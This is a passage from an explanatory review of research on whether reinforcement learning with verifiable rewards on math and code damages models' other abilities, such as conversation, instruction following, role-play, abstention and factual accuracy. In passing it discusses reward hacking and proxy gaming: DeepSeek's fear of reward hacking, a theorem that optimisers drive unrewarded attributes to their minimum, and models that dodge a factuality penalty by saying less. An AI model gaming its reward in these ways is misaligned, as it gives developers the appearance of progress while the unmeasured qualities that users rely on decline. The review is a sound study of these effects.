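Reinforcement learning itself also limits how far a model changes. In RLVR, a model learns from responses it wrote (on-policy training), whereas in imitation training it learns from responses someone else wrote. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that on-policy training keeps the model closer to where it started.

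Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly and briefly 30% of the time, correctly and at length 10% of the time, wrongly 40% of the time, and with "I don't know" the other 20%. If we discard every response that the verifier rejects, 75% of the remaining responses are brief and 25% are long, the same three-to-one ratio as before. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the response distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model. In this example the divergence is ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92. Imitating a textbook that contains only long solutions would also make the model correct every time, but the divergence would be ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30.

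They also show that reinforcement learning with a 1-or-0 reward ends up at the closest model that always earns the reward. The proof assumes an idealized, mathematically convex set of possible models, which real neural networks need not form, so it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the outcome of a particular run. Even the closest such model loses the ability to admit ignorance, because a model that always earns the reward never abstains. In the example, the 20% of responses that admitted ignorance disappear. On-policy training therefore limits accidental damage but doesn't protect an ability that conflicts with the reward.

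The experiments broadly support the idea. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on new tasks with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. Its scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly unchanged, while imitation training lowered them. It is less certain how closely forgetting tracks divergence. In their language-model experiments, divergence on the new task explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 in its own tests, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues also say that nobody knows how the relationship behaves in the largest models.

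Drift seems treatable, even without a way to score the threatened ability. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) concludes that forgetting is avoidable if training also holds the model steady on text like its pretraining data, which the model can generate itself. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* proposes a similar replay of general material during RLVR, and Ouyang and colleagues did much the same when they mixed pretraining text into preference training. But according to *Forgetting in Language Models*, the model must have enough capacity to hold both the old and the new. Most of that paper's experiments used models of up to 46 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the larger reasoning models discussed above, so capacity may be much less of a problem for those. If it did run short, gains in some abilities would come at the expense of others.

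### Effort goes where the score is

Economists have a well-developed theory of such competition. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop promoting curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of teaching the basic skills on the test.

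In their main model, a worker divides a limited amount of attention among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total. A bonus for one task then draws attention away from all the others. They apply this to a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's care and courtesy, and the job is worthless without some care. Any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to give no attention to care, so the best contract pays a fixed wage without a bonus. This result assumes that the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and will divide it as the owner asks.

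The conclusion changes if the tasks help each other. Suppose a school can measure basic skills perfectly but can't measure creative thinking. The best bonus for basic skills is then:

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more effort on creative thinking. $C_{12}$ is how much extra effort on one changes the cost of extra effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the cost of extra effort on creative thinking rises as the teacher does more of it. The school should cut the bonus, possibly below zero, if the two tasks compete ($C_{12}$ is positive), and raise it if teaching one makes it easier to teach the other ($C_{12}$ is negative). Holmstrom and Milgrom say that one shortcoming of their main model is that it excludes tasks that help each other.

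Researchers have since extended the argument to AI. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car. A designer can easily reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but not for making room for other drivers. The paper warns that a reward focused on the measurable task may worsen performance on the unmeasurable one. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the same theory to AI systems more formally.

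The comparison with workers is loose because a model's abilities persist in its weights. A teacher has to give pupils attention every day, and if the teacher stops encouraging creative thinking, they will go without that encouragement. If a developer uses a month's computing power on mathematics, the model's prose may drift, but the lack of further training on prose doesn't itself cause a decline. From scarce computing power alone, we should therefore expect unscored abilities to stand still while scored ones advance.

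It is also unclear whether a model's abilities compete. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly found one. In cases like this, learning to think at length helps a model answer a simple factual question, so the reward for reasoning should be stronger under the economists' formula.

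The theory fits developers better than it fits models. A company has limited staff and computing power, customers and rivals watch its benchmark scores, and few benchmarks measure the quality of prose. This puts it in much the same position as the teacher. A larger budget would not always solve the problem, though, since DeepSeek limited its use of reward models because it feared reward hacking.

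Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job, so that one worker gets strong incentives for the tasks that are easy to measure and another gets weak incentives for the rest. Developers can do something similar by training separate models or using separate training stages. DeepSeek's brief use of reward models at the end of R1's training amounts to a weak incentive for a poorly measured task. But Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that some tasks, such as producing quickly and producing well, can't always go to different people. A reasoning model has the same difficulty when a single paragraph must be both correct and pleasant to read.

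### When an omission becomes a loss

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a harsher conclusion about a system whose reward includes only some of the attributes that people value. In the paper's model, all the attributes draw on a shared budget, so once the budget is fully used, raising one means lowering another. The paper proves that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward will be at its lowest possible level. If any of them were above its minimum, the system could still lower it to gain more reward.

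One of their examples is a website that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue, the quality of their engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community. The squares of these four quantities can't add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total value of 16. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement at first raises the total, which reaches 20 when all four quantities are 5. But it keeps increasing revenue and engagement until they are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The total is then about 14.1, which is less than at the start.

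The theorem needs two more assumptions to show that outcomes become arbitrarily bad rather than just worse. The attributes must be able to fall far enough, and extreme trade-offs between them must be either impossible or undesirable. All the results also assume that the system pursues its reward to the limit.

Language-model training meets these conditions poorly for most abilities. Better reasoning can improve factual accuracy, contrary to the assumption that every gain uses up a shared budget. A large model may also be far from the limits of its capacity. Developers train for a finite number of steps, often with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and can return to an earlier copy if a later one is worse.

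Abstention is the exception because it literally shares a budget with answering. A model either attempts a question or declines it, so attempting more questions means declining fewer. When the reward depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong, a model gets the best possible score by never abstaining.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid this outcome. The system can hold the attributes missing from the reward fixed while it improves the others, which is roughly how KL penalties and replay are meant to work. Or people can monitor the results and update the reward. If the system wastes nothing and the reward always covers what people currently care about most, small steps are certain to improve the outcome until those priorities even out. In their model, combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. The pessimistic theorem therefore applies to an incomplete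 reward that nobody revises. Developers revise their rewards between models, and sometimes during a training run. But they can only correct a decline they notice, and they will notice a rise in false birthdays much sooner than a gradual flattening of prose.

### Telling the explanations apart

Training that marks answers only right or wrong should actively reduce abstention on questions where the model sometimes abstains and sometimes guesses correctly. The loss should stop, and could reverse, once wrong answers score lower than abstentions. If abstention kept falling under a well-chosen penalty for wrong answers, something else would have to be causing the decline.

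Drift should also cause losses, but scattered ones that depend more on how far the model has moved from its starting point than on how the reward scores each ability. Replaying general text should reduce these losses even if nobody scores the affected abilities. Scoring one ability would probably protect it but not related abilities that remain unscored.

If developers have only neglected an ability, a model should be as good at it after reasoning training as before. The ability would look weak only in comparison with the model's mathematics or with a more polished rival. That may be all that happened to o1-preview's writing. Such a gap closes when someone finds a score worth training on. Until then, it can widen with every new model, even if the writing never gets worse.

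## Does training on math and code damage other abilities or only fail to improve them?

In controlled experiments so far, RLVR on math has mostly improved other abilities or left them unchanged, with some losses in following detailed instructions and in role-playing. Training a model to imitate worked solutions has done much more damage. Unlike comparisons of released models, these experiments can vary the data, the reward or the starting model one at a time.

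### Changing the questions and the reward separately

Yin and colleagues studied whether training a model on math makes it better at conversation, and vice versa. Ordinary RLVR uses both different questions and a different reward from preference training, and their experiment separates the effects of these two differences.

Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, and used 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition math problems, questions from many subjects with reference answers, or open-ended chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model. Every run used the same optimizer, with 60 rounds of 1,024 responses.

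Two of their tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, measure conversation. AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for the judge model's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard works similarly but uses harder requests and an older version of GPT-4 for comparison. The table shows percentages, including scores on MATH500 (math problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks).

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
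|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half math, half chat | Verifier for math, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
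| Half math, half chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |

Math RLVR raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 4.3 to 29.9. It also improved programming by 24 points, although the math problems included almost no programming. Training on chat with a reward model raised the win rate to 61.2 and nearly matched math RLVR on MATH500. It fell behind only on the hardest competition problems, scoring 11.7% on AIME against math RLVR's 14.3%.

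The lower chat scores came more from the math problems than from the verifier. When Yin and colleagues kept the math problems and replaced the verifier with the reward model, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by only 4.4 points. A reward model can do little to improve conversation if every question is a math problem. When they kept the reward model and replaced the math problems with chat requests, the win rate rose by 26.9 points.

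Both verifier runs gained more than 25 points on AlpacaEval 2, so Yin and colleagues go too far in concluding that gains in conversation require a reward model. The plateau they describe does appear in math RLVR, whose win rate was 27.2 after five passes through the data, 29.7 after ten and 29.9 after fifteen. But the verifier run on many subjects was still improving, from 27.6 to 31.2 to 35.1. More questions of that kind may not help much, though, because General-Reasoner used the same verifier and 46 times as many prompts but scored only 30.3.

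The pattern also appeared in a model twice the size. Math RLVR raised Qwen3-8B-Base's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 14.2 to 35.6, while chat training raised it to 63.6. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the 4B models much lower scores but ranked them in the same order: 8.9 for math RLVR and 21.9 for chat training. It did not score the base model, so its scores confirm that chat training works better but don't show how much math RLVR helped.

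The mixed runs test the claim that RLVR harms an ability even when the training also rewards it. The run that combined math RLVR with chat training scored 46.5 on AlpacaEval 2, far below the 61.2 for chat alone, but it had only half as much chat training. A fairer comparison is with a shorter run on about 3,000 chat prompts, which trained on roughly the same number of chat responses (30,700) and no math problems. That run scored 46.4. Adding math RLVR therefore doesn't seem to have hurt the model's conversation, and the mixed run scored 81.0 on MATH500 instead of 78.6. These are single runs, so small differences mean little, but a large harmful effect should have been visible.

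### What a base model has to lose

A base model is poorly suited to testing whether training damages conversation, because it has never learned to converse well. Almost any training that teaches it to answer a question and stop will look like an improvement. The share of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses on Arena-Hard that ran to the 4,096-token limit fell from 25.6% before training to 3.2% after math RLVR. Part of the gain in conversation probably came from learning to finish an answer, and a gain that large could hide some loss of tone or tact.

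A model already trained to hold conversations has more conversational skill to lose. Yin and colleagues repeated some of their runs on one such model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Math RLVR moved its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2, while chat training raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. Math RLVR therefore didn't damage the model's conversation, but it didn't improve it much either. It also improved the model's math only slightly, raising its MATH500 score from 43.6 to 46.8, so the training may have changed the model too little to cause harm.

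In another experiment, the 4B model went through a full course of chat training and then one of math RLVR. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 61.2 to 52.2, the clearest sign of damage in the study, but its Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 79.4 to 80.2. When the second course used questions from many subjects instead, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate barely changed, at 60.4.

The nine-point fall may be partly noise. During the last five passes of chat training, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 16 points and the uncorrected rate by 10, so the math training may have started from an unusually high score. Yin and colleagues repeated only one configuration with a different random seed, and the two runs' win rates differed by 1.5 points. Random variation would have to be much larger here to explain the whole fall.

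Shenfeld and colleagues also started with a finished assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and trained it with little forgetting. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks, including IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. The result is fairly robust because the team trained dozens of models on math, chemistry questions and tool use, with different settings. But none of the six benchmarks measures open-ended conversation.

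*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from a fuller training recipe. Nvidia trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on human preferences, instruction following, math, programming and software engineering, in that order. Wang and colleagues report that the later stages rarely lowered scores from earlier ones. The 8B model finished with an Arena-Hard score of 87.9, which was 17.9 points higher than before reinforcement learning. At least most of its conversational gains therefore survived the later training on other skills.

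These results are more consistent with a plateau in open-ended conversation than with damage to it. Learning to answer math problems improves conversation in models that are bad at it and leaves it mostly unchanged in models that are already good.

### Imitation does more harm

The reasoning models with large abstention losses in AbstentionBench were trained by imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this method directly with reinforcement learning.

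Copies of Qwen3-14B-Base were trained on the same 47,000 math problems. One learned by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Two others imitated correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, one with its long thinking and one without. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation with thinking | Imitation without thinking |
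|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table, though the gain in instruction following was tiny. Imitation with thinking improved competition math by almost as much but lowered all the non-math scores. Some of those losses must be failures to give a usable answer. On HaluEval, for example, a model must tell factual content from hallucinations, so guessing should score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model rarely answered in a form that could be scored.

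Huan and colleagues also looked at which words the training had changed. When the request was for a resignation email, only 14 tokens in the reinforcement-trained model's response ranked differently in the base model's predictions. In an imitation-trained model's response, 158 did, including many instances of "Wait", which is common in written-out math reasoning but has little use in such an email.

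The comparison isn't perfectly matched because the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model's weights, was 50 times higher for imitation than for reinforcement learning. The two methods often need different rates, but imitation might have done less harm at a lower one.

In their wider survey of released models, Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement-trained models usually carried their gains over to non-reasoning tasks, while imitation-trained models usually got worse at them. But in the main comparison, seven of the nine imitation-trained models started from finished assistants and all five reinforcement-trained models started from base models, so the imitation-trained models had more ability to lose.

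Even so, other studies also find heavy losses from imitation. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that imitation training lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. In one case, a model that had specialized in nutrition acknowledged that a question was not about food in 99.6% of such cases before the training and in only 10.7% afterwards.

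The harm seems to come from which solutions a model imitates, not from imitation itself. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model to imitate the outputs of a reinforcement-trained one, it learned the new task and kept its old abilities about as well as the reinforcement-trained model did. If the choice of solutions causes the harm, many of the early losses came from a shortcut that developers can avoid.

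Some models go through both imitation training and reinforcement learning, which makes the cause of a loss harder to identify. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) examines Goedel-Prover-V2, a model that writes computer-checkable proofs in Lean. Its developers started from Qwen3-32B, trained it to imitate 1.8 million formal-math examples and then applied reinforcement learning on Lean problems. The model lost much of its general ability to use tools. Training on just 100 examples of tool use in Lean then greatly improved its tool use, even on tasks unrelated to Lean. So few examples could hardly have taught the whole skill from scratch, which suggests that the earlier training had suppressed the skill without erasing it.

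### Following instructions

Math RLVR has caused little or no loss in average scores on ordinary requests with checkable instructions. Results are worse when a model has to follow instructions while solving a difficult problem. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF to test this, a benchmark of 420 math problems, each with one to three extra demands, such as writing everything in lowercase or using no commas. A response passes only if it meets all of them. The best of the 23 reasoning models tested passed 50.7% of the time.

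They then trained four base models themselves. Math RLVR lowered the pass rate of all four, but only Qwen2.5-7B's fell by much, from 15.95% to 10.48% (67 problems to 44). The other three solved two, four and eight fewer problems. All four models did poorly before training, so their scores had little room to fall. Imitation training lowered the pass rate more than RLVR did for every model but one, and it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's to 7.86%.

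Most of Qwen2.5-7B's loss disappeared when Fu and colleagues added a small reward for using markers that separate the reasoning from the final answer. Its pass rate then reached 14.52%, although the new reward did not check whether the model followed the instructions. Part of the damage may therefore have come from how the model formatted its output. The same reward made almost no difference to the two base models that already specialized in math.

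Response length seems to matter more than reinforcement learning itself. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues continued RLVR on a small reasoning model while changing the maximum response length during training. Responses over the limit received no reward.

| Maximum length in training | Followed all instructions (%) | Average math score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.14 | 36.13 |
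| About 1,000 tokens | 19.05 | 28.73 |
| About 2,000 tokens | 16.43 | 36.32 |
| About 4,000 tokens | 16.91 | 40.03 |
| About 8,000 tokens | 14.29 | 39.82 |

Training with the shortest limit on thinking length improved instruction following and made math worse, while the longest limit improved math and made instruction following worse. The reward was the same in every run, so rewarding correct answers doesn't have to reduce instruction following, but it can when it encourages the model to think for longer.

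Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the user's instructions and the final answer. To test this, they prolonged the reasoning slightly and then repeated the instructions at the end. The share of problems on which Qwen3-32B followed every instruction rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, so the model could evidently follow many of the instructions it had been missing. But its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%, and Fu and colleagues see an "inherent trade-off" between reasoning and following instructions. They may be right, but interrupting a model's reasoning could also lower its accuracy for other reasons.

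Yin and colleagues would not have seen this effect in their experiments, because they trained without a thinking mode and tested only single exchanges. After training, typical responses to MATH500 problems were still only about 430 to 560 tokens long, close to the base model's. Their results are good evidence about the effects of rewarding correct answers but provide little evidence about the effects of thinking at length.

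Average scores can also hide changes in which instructions a model can follow. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on math with RLVR and then sampled 32 responses to each IFEval prompt. The average success rate rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts with at least one successful response fell by 9.8 points. The same thing happened with a second model and a second instruction benchmark.

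Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of prompts it can solve. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on each of two prompts, which gives it about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts on each. If training makes it succeed every time on one prompt and never on the other, its average rises from 10% to 50%, but it can now solve only one of the two. The model has improved for a user who asks once, but a developer can no longer use the second prompt to train it further, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce.

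Wei and colleagues found that the largest changes in the model's predictions came at the first word or so of a response. Training had mostly raised the probability of openings that were already among the model's likely choices. This fits a change in default behaviour better than a broad loss of ability. However, they ran each training configuration only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs.

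It is also unclear how much this narrowing hinders later training on conversation. When Yin and colleagues gave a model math RLVR before chat training, it scored 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 61.2 for a model given only chat training. But it scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard (80.3 against 79.4), and its MATH500 score of 83.2 was the best of their 4B models.

### Staying in character

Role-playing is closer to the uncheckable abilities, since there is no exact test of whether a model sounds like a kindergartener or a lawyer. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, trained a finished assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with RLVR on grade-school math problems. They then tested its role-playing on PersonaGym, a benchmark that assigns a character to a model and asks it questions. Two judge models scored five aspects of its responses.

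| Aspect | Before | After math RLVR | After RLVR with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying consistent with the character | 3.19 | 3.06 | 3.41 |
| Speaking like the character | 2.44 | 2.13 | 2.44 |
| Choosing fitting actions | 2.69 | 2.84 | 2.97 |
| Justifying actions | 2.59 | 2.66 | 2.53 |
| Avoiding toxic responses | 2.91 | 3.25 | 3.03 |
| Average | 2.76 | 2.79 | 2.87 |

Math RLVR made the model slightly worse at keeping to its character and clearly worse at speaking like it. The other three scores rose, so the overall average went up a little. The aspect scores all look like averages of 32 whole-number ratings, which would be one from each judge for each of the 16 characters. If so, consistency fell by only four points in total and speech by ten. Judge models could easily vary by four points. The drop in speech is more convincing, but it comes from a single small experiment.

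Oh and colleagues offer an explanation for why a verifier that never looks at style could still change it. If some styles lead to correct answers more often, training will favour them. Under a simplified model of RLVR with a KL penalty, the probability of using a style $s$ on a problem $x$ becomes:

$$\pi^*(s \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s \mid x)\,\big[1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu(s,x)\big]$$

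Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s \mid x)$ is the style's probability before training, $\mu(s,x)$ is how often the style leads to a correct answer, and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer like a textbook, which is right 80% of the time, or like a small child, which is right 20% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.5, training reduces the share of childlike answers from 50% to about 27%. A weaker penalty would reduce it further. The formula assumes that style and reasoning are separable, which Oh and colleagues admit is a simplification.

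This means the reward can discourage some kinds of writing even though nobody scored them. A childlike explanation, unlike an admission of ignorance, can still end in the right number, so the pressure should be strongest where an unusual voice interferes with solving the problem.

Their remedy was to put descriptions of randomly chosen characters in front of the math problems. They kept the same verifier, so training did not require a score for role-playing. The training characters were different from the test characters. The model's consistency rose to 3.41, above its level before any training, and its score for speaking like the character returned to 2.44. Its accuracy on grade-school math was 86.4%, about the same as the 86.1% after ordinary math RLVR. The loss therefore depended on the prompts as well as the reward, much as in the experiments on conversation.

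The role-playing result, like the small losses in instruction following, is weak evidence of damage to a particular skill. Neither shows a general decline in language ability. Role-playing is also only one part of good writing, since a model could keep a character's voice and still write a dull story.

### Short experiments and long training runs

All of these controlled experiments are small by the standards of a leading developer. A run by Yin and colleagues scored 61,440 responses, and the reinforcement-trained model that Huan and colleagues compared with an imitation-trained one went through 140 training steps. Each figure is about 1% of the corresponding figure for R1-Zero. Damage that builds up gradually might not appear in such short runs.

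*Beyond Reasoning Gains* found that open reasoning models had got worse at core abilities such as perception and faithfulness, and it warns that prolonged RLVR without protective measures can make models forget basic skills. The developers of those open models may have changed other things as well, so RLVR may not fully explain the decline. The paper's own training experiments used 3- and 7-billion-parameter models that handle both images and text, so the losses may not carry over to larger models or to text alone.

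The Nvidia models are evidence against damage, since their conversational scores remained high after a full sequence of training stages. But their recipe also included instruction-following rewards and a wide range of earlier training data, so math RLVR alone may preserve less. A slow loss of polish over thousands of steps is also possible, and runs as short as those Yin and colleagues used, three hours on eight graphics processors, would probably miss it.

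## Can the lost abilities be restored by rewarding them?

Rewarding a lost ability usually brings much of it back, at least where someone can build a check for it. Researchers have restored abstention and calibration in small models by changing the reward or the training problems, and accuracy typically fell by a few points or less. OpenAI used a similar approach in GPT-5. These results are evidence against the damage claim, that RLVR harms an ability even when the training also rewards it. The evidence on factual accuracy is more mixed, and some repairs worked much better on the kinds of problems used in training than on other kinds.

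### Problems with no answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how much RLVR reduces abstention and then tried to prevent the loss. To get math problems that look ordinary but can't be solved, they had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite problems from a public collection of about 40,000, mostly from competitions. The model could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentioned, or remove the question.

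In one of these problems, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. The rewritten version omits the starting number. The list could then run from 1 to 69 with 7 missing or from 27 to 44 with 37 missing, so there is no single answer. After ordinary RLVR, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

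Some of the rewritten problems were faulty. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 300 and judged about 87% of o3-mini's changes to be correct, so the training probably penalized some good answers.

Shi and colleagues trained four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, adding an instruction to every problem to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Ordinary RLVR reduced abstention in all four models, in some cases by more than 80% in relative terms. On one set of math word problems, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%. But abstention was already low before training, when no model abstained on more than about a fifth of the unanswerable questions on average.

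The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones. "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 on those problems and still 0 on the rest. Each cell in the table shows the result of ordinary RLVR, followed by the result with the unanswerable problems included. The last column is the average of five math tests.

| Model | Abstention, unanswerable math (%) | Abstention, unanswerable factual questions (%) | Accuracy, answerable math (%) |
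|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 52.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 53.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 33.8 → 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 49.4 → 47.2 |

Three of the models ended up abstaining far more often than they had before any training. The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems in training, and its average abstention rate reached about 90% when that share was 30%. But too many unanswerable problems made the models worse at math. At a 50% share, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

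This repair still marks every response 1 or 0, unlike a penalty for wrong answers. "I don't know" becomes the correct answer to some questions, but it scores 0 on a solvable problem, even if the model can't solve it. The repair still rewards some caution. Suppose the model can't tell which problems are unanswerable and has a probability $p$ of solving one that is answerable. Answering then scores $0.9p$ on average and abstaining scores 0.1, so abstaining is better whenever $p$ is below about 11%. This could explain part of the lost accuracy, since a model might abstain on hard problems that it would occasionally have solved.

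Shi and colleagues also argue that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge in general, because after training only on math they also abstained on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. This is encouraging, but the evaluation included no answerable factual questions. A model that said "I don't know" to everything except solvable math problems would have scored just as well.

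### Checking facts in the reasoning

A developer can reward abstention knowing only whether a problem has an answer, but rewarding factual accuracy requires a check on what the model says. Li and Ng (2025) built such a check in *The Hallucination Dilemma* after comparing six pairs of models, each with one ordinary and one reasoning model.

The reasoning models hallucinated more than ordinary models on all three tests. For example, DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model. On HaluEval, where a model must pick the correct answer from two candidates, R1 scored 51.8% and V3 scored 70.6%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 38.4% on HaluEval, and a model of the same size trained on R1's outputs scored 11.6%.

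These comparisons are weak evidence about RLVR. Four of the six reasoning models had learned by imitation, and the lowest HaluEval scores probably reflect unusable answers, as in the experiment by Huan and colleagues. o1 was an exception in Li and Ng's results, doing better than GPT-4o on all three tests. Yao and colleagues had found R1 slightly better than its ordinary counterpart at recalling facts, so the direction of the change depends partly on the test.

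Li and Ng suggest three reasons why a right-or-wrong reward might cause hallucination. One is that learning becomes unstable when a model rarely gets a question right, because most attempts teach it nothing and an occasional success causes a large update. In their simplified analysis, the variance of an update divided by the square of its average is $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer. The ratio is 1 when $p$ is 0.5 but 99 when $p$ is 0.01. They also argue that a model must keep trying varied answers to find one that earns a reward, which increases the risk of false statements. Finally, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so nothing pushes it to change.

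All three arguments explain why training might fail to make a model more accurate, but they don't explain as well why it would make the model less accurate. A simpler explanation for the decline is that the reward ignores whether the reasoning is true. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of R1's errors to mistaken reasoning steps.

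Their remedy was to check the reasoning sentence by sentence. Each factual training question came with passages from Wikipedia, and a separate model compared every sentence with them. A sentence scored 1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 if they did neither. The reward for a response with $N$ sentences was:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $r_j$ is the score of sentence $j$. If a response had a positive advantage but one of its sentences contradicted the evidence, the algorithm also made the advantage negative for that sentence. In the earlier example about adding the numbers from 1 to 100, the training would still reinforce the correct arithmetic but discourage the false remark about Newton, as long as the evidence covered that remark.

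Li and Ng trained models on about 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 math problems. Their method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base's scores from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, and from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500. Base models improve easily on such tests, so ordinary RLVR on the same data is a more useful comparison. Li and Ng's method scored higher than ordinary RLVR on both HaluEval and MATH-500. It also did better than adding the factual scores to the reward without correcting individual sentences. In this experiment, rewarding true statements did not hurt math performance.

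A similar project had much smaller effects. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to imitate correct answers from R1, then used reinforcement learning to reward format, correct answers and factual reasoning. The factual reward counted the statements in the reasoning that Wikipedia supported, up to 15, and applied only when the final answer was wrong.

For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it attempted rose from 1.9% to 4.6%. But the imitation step followed by a reward for format alone was enough to raise it to 3.7%. On a Chinese version of the test, that simpler training did slightly better than the full method, 14.4% to 13.9%. A second model, which had already been through reinforcement learning, got slightly worse on SimpleQA. The reward may have been part of the problem, because it didn't penalize false statements.

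A poorly designed reward can make a repairable loss look permanent. For example, a model penalized for false statements can avoid errors by saying less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), by researchers at Meta and the University of Washington, reports that models trained with a simple factuality reward gave less detailed or less relevant answers. The researchers then rewarded detail and relevance as well as accuracy. Hallucination fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six tests of long answers, while the answers became 23% more detailed and no less helpful overall.

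### Rewarding honest confidence

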